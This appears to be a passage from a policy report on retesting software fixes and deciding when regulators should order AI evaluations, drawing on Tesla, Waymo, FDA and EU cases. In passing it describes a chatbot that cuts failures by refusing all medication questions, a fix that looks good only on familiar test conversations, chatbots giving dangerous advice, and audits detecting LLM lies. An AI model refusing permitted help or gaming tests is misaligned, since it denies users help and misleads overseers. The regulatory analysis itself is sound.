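The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, already investigates whether software fixes work. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to update Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, 29 of them fatal. In 211 of the crashes, 13 of them fatal, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of these frontal crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before the crash.

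Tesla's update made warnings larger, monitored drivers more strictly in some situations and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. But 20 crashes then occurred in cars with the update. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix was adequate, covering an estimated 2,031,220 vehicles, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

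Of the 20 crashes in NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), nine were frontal, six followed a loss of grip, and in five the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. The agency's engineers had also tested the update and, with the cabin camera covered, found no difference in when the warnings began before and after it. One part of the update was optional, and drivers could switch it on or off even while the car was moving. Tesla had also released updates for related problems without including them in the recall, and NHTSA asked why.

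The crash counts don't establish whether the fix worked. Crashes appeared to fall from about 17 a month between August 2022 and August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 of the same three types, to fewer than five a month after the recall, with 20 in four and a half months. But the update reached cars gradually, and the later count was preliminary. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash. NHTSA found that the cars mostly sent data only when a crash set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report.

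The agency therefore asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked for a log of every relevant change since July 2023, with the date, the reason, and the old and new software versions. Tesla had to list changes it might make in the next 120 days and identify the software in each car at the time of its crash. The company could face a civil penalty of up to $27,168 per violation per day if it failed to answer.

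By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In the same month, it stopped including Autopilot in new cars. By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the investigation began, there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed it. Outsiders can't easily judge the fix because Tesla asked the agency to keep its entire first response confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024).

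Regulators can find it hard even to establish which cars have a given update. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) extended another investigation of Tesla, partly to find out which cars had received an improved system for detecting poor visibility and which could run it.

### When a fix ends the case

A software fix sometimes ends an investigation. In April 2026 NHTSA closed its inquiry into a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla with a phone, after the company updated the software. The agency knew of about 100 crashes, mostly minor, and no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In June the agency closed an investigation of power-steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas, which the company had recalled for a software fix in early 2025, according to Quartz (2026).

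The self-driving taxi company Waymo also fixed its software during an investigation, but the result was less reassuring. In October 2025, NHTSA began examining reports that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and decided two weeks later to make it a formal recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

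The US accident investigator, the NTSB, says the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. It is examining a further incident that happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo installed the fix. A larger fleet or closer attention from schools might partly explain this. But if NHTSA had stopped collecting reports once Waymo announced the fix, it would have missed most of the evidence.

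The Commission can still fine a model's provider for a breach involving version A, within a time limit, even if version B is safe. The regulator may reasonably decide that a quick and complete fix makes a fine unnecessary, but it would need test results to know that the fix was complete.

### Planning and recording updates in advance

The FDA can approve some future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. A change that follows the plan doesn't need a new application.

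Suppose the FDA clears software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, along with a plan for changing it. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the software on scans from more hospitals, as long as each new version still detects at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the manufacturer wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would have to apply again. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to notify the agency if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

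This approach suits a device with one task, because the manufacturer can predict most changes and measure their effects. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot can't write such a plan for everything the chatbot does, but it could write one for a single failure. If an evaluation found that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about medication, for example, the regulator and the provider could agree on a test that every later version must pass before release.

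UN Regulation 156 focuses on keeping records of car software updates. It applies in the EU, Japan and other countries that have adopted it, but not in the United States. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates, and must assess before each one whether it affects anything that the authorities approved. The manufacturer must also keep a register of the software as it was before and after each update, with data for checking that nobody has altered the files.

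The manufacturer can also give the approved software an identification number for each safety regulation it affects, such as the one on steering. If an update requires a new or extended approval, the number must change. An inspector can read the number from the car instead of relying on the model name or the owner's memory. Chatbot providers could similarly attach a version number to every exported conversation, covering the instructions, filters and routing as well as the weights. A regulator could then group complaints by version and notice if most began after one update, though the number would not show whether a version was safe.

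### What a retest can establish

Suppose testers run 1,000 conversations on version A and find 40 dangerous replies. They run the same number on version B and find ten.

| Version | Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 in 1,000 | 4% | About 2.9% to 5.4% |
| B | 10 in 1,000 | 1% | About 0.5% to 1.8% |

The improvement is almost certainly real for conversations of this kind. If the two versions had the same failure rate, a difference this large would appear by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The size of the improvement is less certain, but version B probably fails between one-eighth and half as often as version A.

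Whether version B is safe enough is a separate question. Ten failures in 1,000 conversations would be inconclusive if the limit were a 1% failure rate. If the regulator extended the test to 3,000 conversations, 19 or fewer failures would count as below the limit. Version B would have about an 88% chance of passing if its true failure rate were 0.5%.

The provider might also have trained version B on the conversations in the complaints. Suppose the testers use 500 conversations that the provider has seen and 500 new ones, and version B fails once in the first group and nine times in the second. The overall failure rate is still 1%, but it is 0.2% for the familiar conversations and 1.8% for the new ones. The fix may have improved version B's responses to the complaint conversations more than its handling of distressed users in general. The new conversations might also simply be harder, so to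 confirm this the testers would have to run them on version A as well, which they couldn't do if the provider had deleted it.

A lower failure rate can also hide a new problem. Version B might avoid dangerous advice about lithium by refusing to discuss medication at all, which would leave a user who had missed a dose without basic information. The testers should therefore include ordinary questions that the chatbot ought to answer. They should also repeat part of the test without filters, to learn whether the provider changed the model or only blocked some of its replies.

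None of these results covers version C. A short test of each update can give early warning if the fault returns. If the test runs 300 conversations and eight or more failures count as an alarm, it would raise an alarm about 91% of the time if the failure rate rose from 1% to 4%, and only about 1% of the time if the rate stayed at 1%. With 20 updates a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be about 20%, so an alarm should lead to a larger test before the regulator takes any other step.

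### What the order should specify

For the chatbot in the timeline, the regulator could include these terms:

- The provider keeps versions A and B, and every version it releases during the evaluation, in working order until the case and any appeals are over.
- It supplies a log of changes from 30 days before the complaint, with the date, reason, components, version numbers and share of users affected. It also lists the changes it plans for the next 30 days.
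- It gives five working days' notice of a routine update, and reports an urgent safety fix no later than the moment of release.
- Testers compare any version meant to fix the fault with version A, using conversations that the provider has not seen. Other updates get the short test.
- Testing resumes if a later version fails the short test, if the provider removes the safeguard that fixed the fault, or if the log turns out to be incomplete.

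The log should start before the complaint because users often write to a regulator weeks after the conversation that upset them. It should list, at least by title, changes that the provider considers irrelevant, since OpenAI's account of GPT-4o shows that a company can misjudge which changes matter. NHTSA likewise asked about updates that Tesla had kept separate from its recall.

The Commission's legal basis for some of these terms is uncertain. The implementing regulation requires a provider to give access to every element of a model that the evaluation needs, but the access rules don't mention earlier versions. The Commission could cite its own guidelines to argue that version A is part of the same model. But if the provider has deleted version A, an access order can't recover it. The Commission could ask for the change log through a request for information. It could more easily secure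 notice of future updates if the provider offered it as a binding commitment.

EU platform law offers a precedent for preserving evidence early. In January 2026, before opening its investigation of Grok, the Commission ordered X to keep internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of the year. Such an order preserves evidence of what a company knew, but testers need a working copy of the system to measure how it behaved.

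### Preserving a version without delaying fixes

Providers may object that an order to freeze a chatbot would prevent them from making it safer, and they would be right about versions in public use. If a regulator had told OpenAI on the Saturday not to change GPT-4o until testers had examined it, users would have had the faulty model for longer. With a million relevant conversations a month, each day's delay in cutting the failure rate from 4% to 1% would mean about 1,000 more dangerous replies.

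Testers can evaluate the old version after the public has stopped using it. The provider can keep a copy, release the new version immediately and give the testers a private connection to the copy. Similarly, aviation investigators secure the wreckage and recorders from one aircraft while the airline repairs the rest of its fleet. A short notice period for routine updates is reasonable, but an urgent fix should never have to wait for permission.

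A provider that keeps old versions has to reserve computing capacity to run them, and some of the tools those versions relied on may have changed. A preserved chatbot may contain users' personal data in its memory, so testers should use accounts created for the evaluation where they can. A version with dangerous abilities also has to be stored securely. The order should therefore cover only the versions whose testing could answer the regulator's question, and it should have an end date.

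Frequent updates can also help a provider avoid scrutiny, because it can answer every bad result by pointing out that it has since released a new version. The regulator can reply that the result remains valid for the version tested, and that the concern continues until a retest shows that the new version is better. Otherwise the regulator could never finish evaluating a chatbot that its provider updated every month.

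### Models that nobody can recall

Preservation is easy when a developer publishes its model's weights. Anyone can keep version A and confirm that two copies are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so a hash can't show whether a modified copy behaves differently. A harmless conversion to a smaller file format produces a new hash, and so does training that removes the model's safeguards.

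A model is much harder to fix once people have downloaded it. When the developer publishes version B, people who downloaded version A can keep using it. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model, and websites can stop offering the files, but these steps would only reduce new downloads, not remove existing copies. Someone could also download version B and undo its improvements with further training.

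An evaluation can still help the companies that run these models for other people. If version A gives dangerous advice about medication, they can switch to version B or add a filter, and the authority that supervises each product can check that they did. The testers should therefore publish the hash of the version they tested and explain which safeguards reduced the failures. They should also test common modified copies, because some companies may be using those instead.

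A filter on one company's product offers little protection against dangers such as help with building a weapon, because a malicious user can run an open model privately. Testing for those dangers is most useful before the developer publishes the model. An evaluation ordered afterwards can inform warnings, other defences and the decision whether to publish the next version's weights, but it can't make the first version unavailable.

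## Weighing whether an evaluation is worth ordering

The law may let an authority order an evaluation that isn't worth ordering. Testing a chatbot protects people only through what the authority does with the results, so a test is useful only if some possible result would change the authority's next decision. If officials would demand the same fix whatever the failure rate, they could demand it now and save the cost of the test.

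EU chemicals law makes this a legal condition. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can make companies study a substance that may be dangerous, but only if the results have a "realistic possibility" of leading to better risk management, according to the *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2022), which concerned the metal antimony. In another case, the board rejected ECHA's request for a reproductive study of carbon tetrachloride, an industrial chemical, as Fieldfisher's *The BoA rejects ECHA's requirement for a particular study* reports. Companies already used the chemical under extensive controls, and ECHA couldn't show that these were inadequate, so even a worrying result might not have changed how the chemical was managed.

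The AI Office could likewise write down, before it orders an evaluation, what it would do after a good result and after a bad one. With the complaints about medication, it would notice early that the AI Act may not let it order a correction. If it could not, the evaluation would be worthwhile only if the provider was likely to fix the chatbot voluntarily or another regulator could use the results.

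### A rule for deciding

Economists call this kind of reasoning value-of-information analysis. In the version that EPA (2023) presents for chemical testing, analysts estimate the expected cost of deciding now, subtract the expected cost of deciding with test results in hand, and then subtract the cost of the test. If an authority would otherwise leave a product alone, it should order an evaluation when:

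p × s × H > (1 − p) × f × L + C

- p is the probability that the defect is real
- s is the probability that the test finds a real defect
- H is the harm that the authority would then avoid
- f is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the test reports a defect in a sound product
- L is the loss if the authority restricts a sound product by mistake
- C is the cost of testing

The left side is the average harm the test would prevent. The right side is the average loss from false alarms plus C, the cost of the test. C should include the provider's costs as well as the authority's, because the test uses the same resources whoever pays for them.

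Suppose the test finds 80% of real defects and gives a false alarm for 5% of sound products. Finding the defect would avoid €50 million of harm, a mistaken restriction would cost €20 million, and the test costs €1 million. If there is a 10% chance that the defect exists, the test prevents €4 million of harm on average. False alarms cost €0.9 million on average, which brings the total cost to €1.9 million. This is less than the harm prevented, so the authority should order the test.

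The test breaks even when p is about 4.9%. The table shows how that figure moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 4.9% |
| Test finds only 30% of real defects | 12.5% |
| False-alarm rate of 20% | 11.4% |
| Harm of €5 million | 40% |
| Harm of €500 million | 0.5% |
| Test costs €5 million | 14.6% |
| Test costs €100,000 | 2.7% |

An authority needs a stronger suspicion to justify ordering a weak test, and a pass on that test is less reassuring. Starting from a 10% chance of a defect, a pass lowers the chance to about 2% if the test finds 80% of defects, but only to about 8% if it finds 30%. An authority that has ordered a weak test may therefore have to order another.

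More access is not always the best way to strengthen a test. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditors saw, how many questions they could ask and how large they were. More questions and a larger network helped more than greater access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had substituted another answer for the model's real one. Seeing one layer of internal activity was crucial in detecting lies by four large language models, while more questions and a larger network helped modestly.

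An authority that can't get inside access might therefore compensate by running more conversations, as long as it doesn't suspect the provider of tampering with the answers. The evidence is limited because the fairness and tampering experiments used small models that the researchers built themselves. Restrictive terms can also weaken a test. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

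Severe harms justify testing on a slight suspicion, but the rule becomes unreliable when the harm is extreme. If H were €50 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.005%, and no official can tell a 0.005% chance from a 0.001% one. Anyone could then justify a test by describing a large enough catastrophe. A legal requirement for concrete grounds helps by making the authority point to facts about the particular model.

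Cheap tests are easier to justify, but because of false alarms, even a free test would break even only at 2.4%. An authority that screens many products cheaply should therefore confirm each bad result before restricting a product.

A quick test can also be better than a thorough one. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compares a five-day animal study, which measures changes in gene activity, with a traditional two-year rodent study. The shorter study is cheaper and presumably less certain, but it was the better choice in most of the case study's scenarios because regulators could act sooner. EPA was assessing its own new method, so it had a stake in the result.

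The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose a version would do €5 million of harm a month if it were defective, and the provider will replace it after a year. If it is defective, a one-month test that finds 60% of defects would avoid an average of €33 million of harm. A six-month test that finds 90% would avoid only €27 million, because the harm would continue for five more months before the test ended.

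### Where the rule breaks down

Officials rarely know p, but they can ask whether it is plausibly above the break-even figure. If experienced staff put p between 15% and 40%, they don't have to settle their disagreement to order a test that breaks even at 4.9%. If their estimates range from 1% to 10%, they should look for cheaper evidence. H may be just as uncertain. If the harm could be anywhere from €10 million to €200 million, the break-even probability ranges from 22% down to 1.2%, and the authority should admit that the calculation doesn't determine whether to order the test.

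The rule also treats a 1% chance of 100 deaths like the certain death of one person, although many people would pay more to prevent the larger disaster. An authority can lift a mistaken restriction, even if the company never recovers all its lost sales, but it can't reverse a death or retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The authority could therefore give irreversible harm extra weight. Doubling H in the original example would lower the break-even probability to 2.5%. The authority should state any extra weight openly so that others can challenge it.

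The rule omits deterrence, though an order to one provider may lead others to test their own products. Under the game-theoretic model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company complies if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty and other losses it would face. If skipping a safety test saves €3 million and detection would cost the company €10 million, the company will run the test only if the chance of detection exceeds 30%. If an order were worth an extra €500,000 as a deterrent, the original test would break even at 3.7%.

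Orders can also discourage providers from looking for faults. If the AI Office responded to every candid report by demanding access to the model, a provider might decide not to run the internal test that would produce the next report. Officials can reduce this risk by giving providers credit for finding and fixing problems themselves, and by reserving orders for cases where a provider's account leaves an important question open.

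Some harms have no sensible price, such as a toy's sexual remarks to a toddler or a hiring tool's rejection of disabled applicants. The authority can describe these harms without converting them to money. It might record, for example, that a €1 million test has an 8% chance of sparing about 50 people serious injury. Someone must still judge whether that chance is worth €1 million, but a minister or judge can see that this is the choice.

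### When another step is better

A request for documents is better than a test if the provider's records would settle the matter. Officials who want to know whether a company ever tested long conversations with distressed users will find the answer in its files, not by running such conversations themselves. But the request needs a deadline. In the antimony case, the company wanted the agency to accept the company's own step-by-step testing programme. The ECHA Board of Appeal held that the agency didn't have to wait for a company to finish generating data, especially when nobody knew when the results would arrive. The programme also might not have produced acceptable evidence.

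A spot test through an ordinary account can also show whether a larger evaluation is worthwhile. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations of a certain kind, and a 90% chance that it does so in only 0.1%. If they run 150 such conversations and see no dangerous advice, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls to about 0.6%, well below the break-even figure. If they see at least one dangerous reply, that chance rises to about 43%. Officials could therefore decide after a few days' work whether to order a €1 million test, provided that they write reasonably like real users.

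If people are in immediate danger, the authority may do better to restrict the product before testing it. With the original figures, testing is better than an immediate restriction only while p is below about 62%. Above that, a test isn't worth its cost, because it is too likely to miss a real defect and too unlikely to spare a sound product from restriction. If the product would do another €15 million of harm during the test, the threshold falls to about 41%. With the weak test, which finds only 30% of defects, the threshold is 33% even if the product does no harm in the meantime. A weak test is therefore worth ordering only when p is between 12.5% and 33%.

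These comparisons assume that the law allows an early restriction, which normally requires stronger grounds than ordering a test does. An authority can sometimes restrict a product while it is being tested, as Germany's old product safety law allowed, and lift the restriction if the product passes. Restricting one function can be enough. For example, a provider could switch off a chatbot's advice on drug dosages for a month and leave the rest available.

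The authority doesn't need an evaluation to establish a fact it can already prove. For example, another demonstration that Grok could produce sexualised images would only have delayed a decision about them. Testing becomes useful again when the company announces a fix.

### Suspicion, routine audits or restraint

Supporters of ordering evaluations on suspicion want scarce testers to go where the danger seems greatest. Stan reports that in July 2026 think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter urging the AI Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise.

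Evidence from workplace safety supports targeting. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a programme in which the US workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. The regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) notes that such agencies can inspect only a tiny proportion of the sites they oversee.

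Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate for a group of Indian factories and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. A regulator's suspicions can therefore be a useful guide even when, as in this case, its information is poor.

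Supporters of routine audits reply that nobody can suspect a problem until someone notices it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) calls for ongoing audits because users change their behaviour in response to a system and find new uses for it after release. Repeated audits can also be more likely to find a fault than a single audit. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an auditor checks eight of a company's 20 safeguards and notices 80% of the faults in those it checks. It has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and about a 69% chance over three annual audits. The chance rises this way only if the auditor chooses the safeguards afresh each time and can notice the fault.

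A full evaluation is usually too expensive for a routine check, so routine audits make most sense as cheap screening. In the original example, testing a product with a 20% chance of a defect gives an average net benefit of €6.2 million, while testing one with a 2% chance loses about €1.2 million. Even a €100,000 audit of the second product would lose about €280,000 because of false alarms. The audit would gain about €600,000 if a follow-up check cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% without missing real defects or adding much cost.

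Those who favour restraint worry that ordering evaluations will hinder innovation. A provider may have to take engineers off a useful product, and a small one may abandon the product. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for government approval of the most capable models before sale, lists reducing the regulatory burden on AI innovation as a major challenge. A shortage of staff at the regulator is another reason for restraint. In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks, according to Stan. The AI Office and its outside evaluators had already struggled to get access to some models.

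The calculation should account for the shortage of staff. If a test would displace another evaluation with an expected net benefit of €2 million, the test's real cost is €3 million rather than €1 million, and the break-even probability rises from 4.9% to 9.8%. An authority with several good cases should start with those offering the most benefit per month of staff time. A staff shortage is a reason to choose carefully or hire more testers, but it doesn't mean that the remaining cases are harmless.

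The objection that required tests hinder innovation is about proportionality, and it doesn't justify treating every test like a ban. An authority should order a test only if the test can answer the authority's question, a less burdensome step wouldn't answer it as well, and the burden is reasonable for the danger involved. This standard may rule out demanding a model's weights to investigate something that testers could measure through the public interface.

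### Hidden harms, headlines and rivals

The greatest weakness of ordering evaluations on suspicion is that harms are under-reported. A man who believes a chatbot's delusions is unlikely to complain about it, and a child may not know how. A regulator that holds back from ordering evaluations makes this worse if it takes a lack of complaints as evidence of safety. Routine audits are less vulnerable to under-reporting, especially if they cover groups and languages that rarely appear in complaints.

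Publicity can distort an authority's priorities in the opposite direction. One shocking case may bring in hundreds of complaints and put politicians under pressure to order something, while a less striking but more harmful fault gets no attention. Officials should count separate incidents rather than articles or complaints, and try to reproduce the failure. Headlines have little effect on a schedule fixed in advance. Restraint can also stop an authority from wasting a test on a scare, but it doesn't help officials recognise which scares are real.

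If the authority orders evaluations in response to complaints, a company might need only a well-written letter to impose an expensive test and bad publicity on a rival. But competitors are also among those best able to recognise a technical fault, so ignoring them would mean losing good evidence. The authority can ask for full transcripts and run the same conversations on the complainant's own product. If both products fail equally often, the result is evidence about the market and gives no reason to single out the rival. Routine audits can't be exploited in this way if companies can't influence the schedule.

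Some harms appear too late for any of these approaches to prevent them. *Certified Safe* recounts how a US company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. After doctors reported deaths, a laboratory found that the medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and inspectors recovered what was left. More than 100 people died. The laboratory test was quick and its result was clear, but nobody ordered it until patients were dying.

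Gradual harms, such as a chatbot user's growing isolation, could take longer to recognise, and an audit would detect them only if somebody had kept the data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and about how people used a system may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Waiting to order an evaluation is most dangerous for these harms, because they may be widespread by the time the evidence is strong. A duty to keep basic usage and failure data costs much less than repeated evaluations and makes later ones more useful.

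The authority should probably order most evaluations on suspicion but reserve some capacity, perhaps a fifth, for checks that don't depend on complaints. These checks would also show whether the authority's suspicions are a good guide to where problems are. Johnson and colleagues could measure the effect of workplace inspections because the regulator had assigned some at random. So few developers make the most capable models that choosing between them at random would achieve little. The authority could instead choose the topic at random, testing one developer on medical advice and another on how its model responds to children.

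### A simulation with a regulator

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) provides little evidence about whether an evaluation is worth ordering, though it looks relevant. It simulates six AI developers over 40 months, along with their customers, funders, an evaluator, the media and a regulator. The simulated regulator responds more strongly as the incident rate passes 5%, 15% and 25%. It can commission audits, but these are advisory and can't block a product.

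When Dave and colleagues removed the regulator from their simulation, the effects on the market were small or changed direction between runs, so they drew no conclusion. This doesn't show that ordered evaluations are useless, because they note that the simulation leaves out the discovery of hidden failures during an audit, which is the main reason to order an evaluation.

The study's main finding is that keeping test questions and scoring private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on ten of thirteen tests but widened it on the other three. In the simulation, the private version of a clinical test gave more credit for general reasoning and less for knowledge. The result depends on weights that the researchers chose, but it suggests that an authority that hides its test conversations from the provider should still have clinicians check that those conversations measure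 the fault in the complaints.

### A checklist for the case file

1. What would the authority do after a bad result, a good one and an inconclusive one? If the answers are the same, it shouldn't order the test.
2. Does the authority have the power to take those steps? If not, would the provider or another regulator act on the results?
3. How many separate incidents are there, and has anyone reproduced the failure?
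4. Could the provider's records or a spot test settle the question within a few weeks?
5. Could somebody suffer serious harm while the test runs? If so, consider an immediate restriction, or one limited to the dangerous function.
6. How likely is the planned test to find the defect, and would more conversations or different access improve it?
7. Is the chance of a real defect plausibly above the break-even figure? Repeat the calculation with less favourable assumptions.
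8. Does the complainant stand to gain from the order, and does its own product have the same fault?
9. Which other evaluation would this one delay?
10. If the authority decides not to order a test, what new fact would reopen the file, and what should the provider preserve until then?
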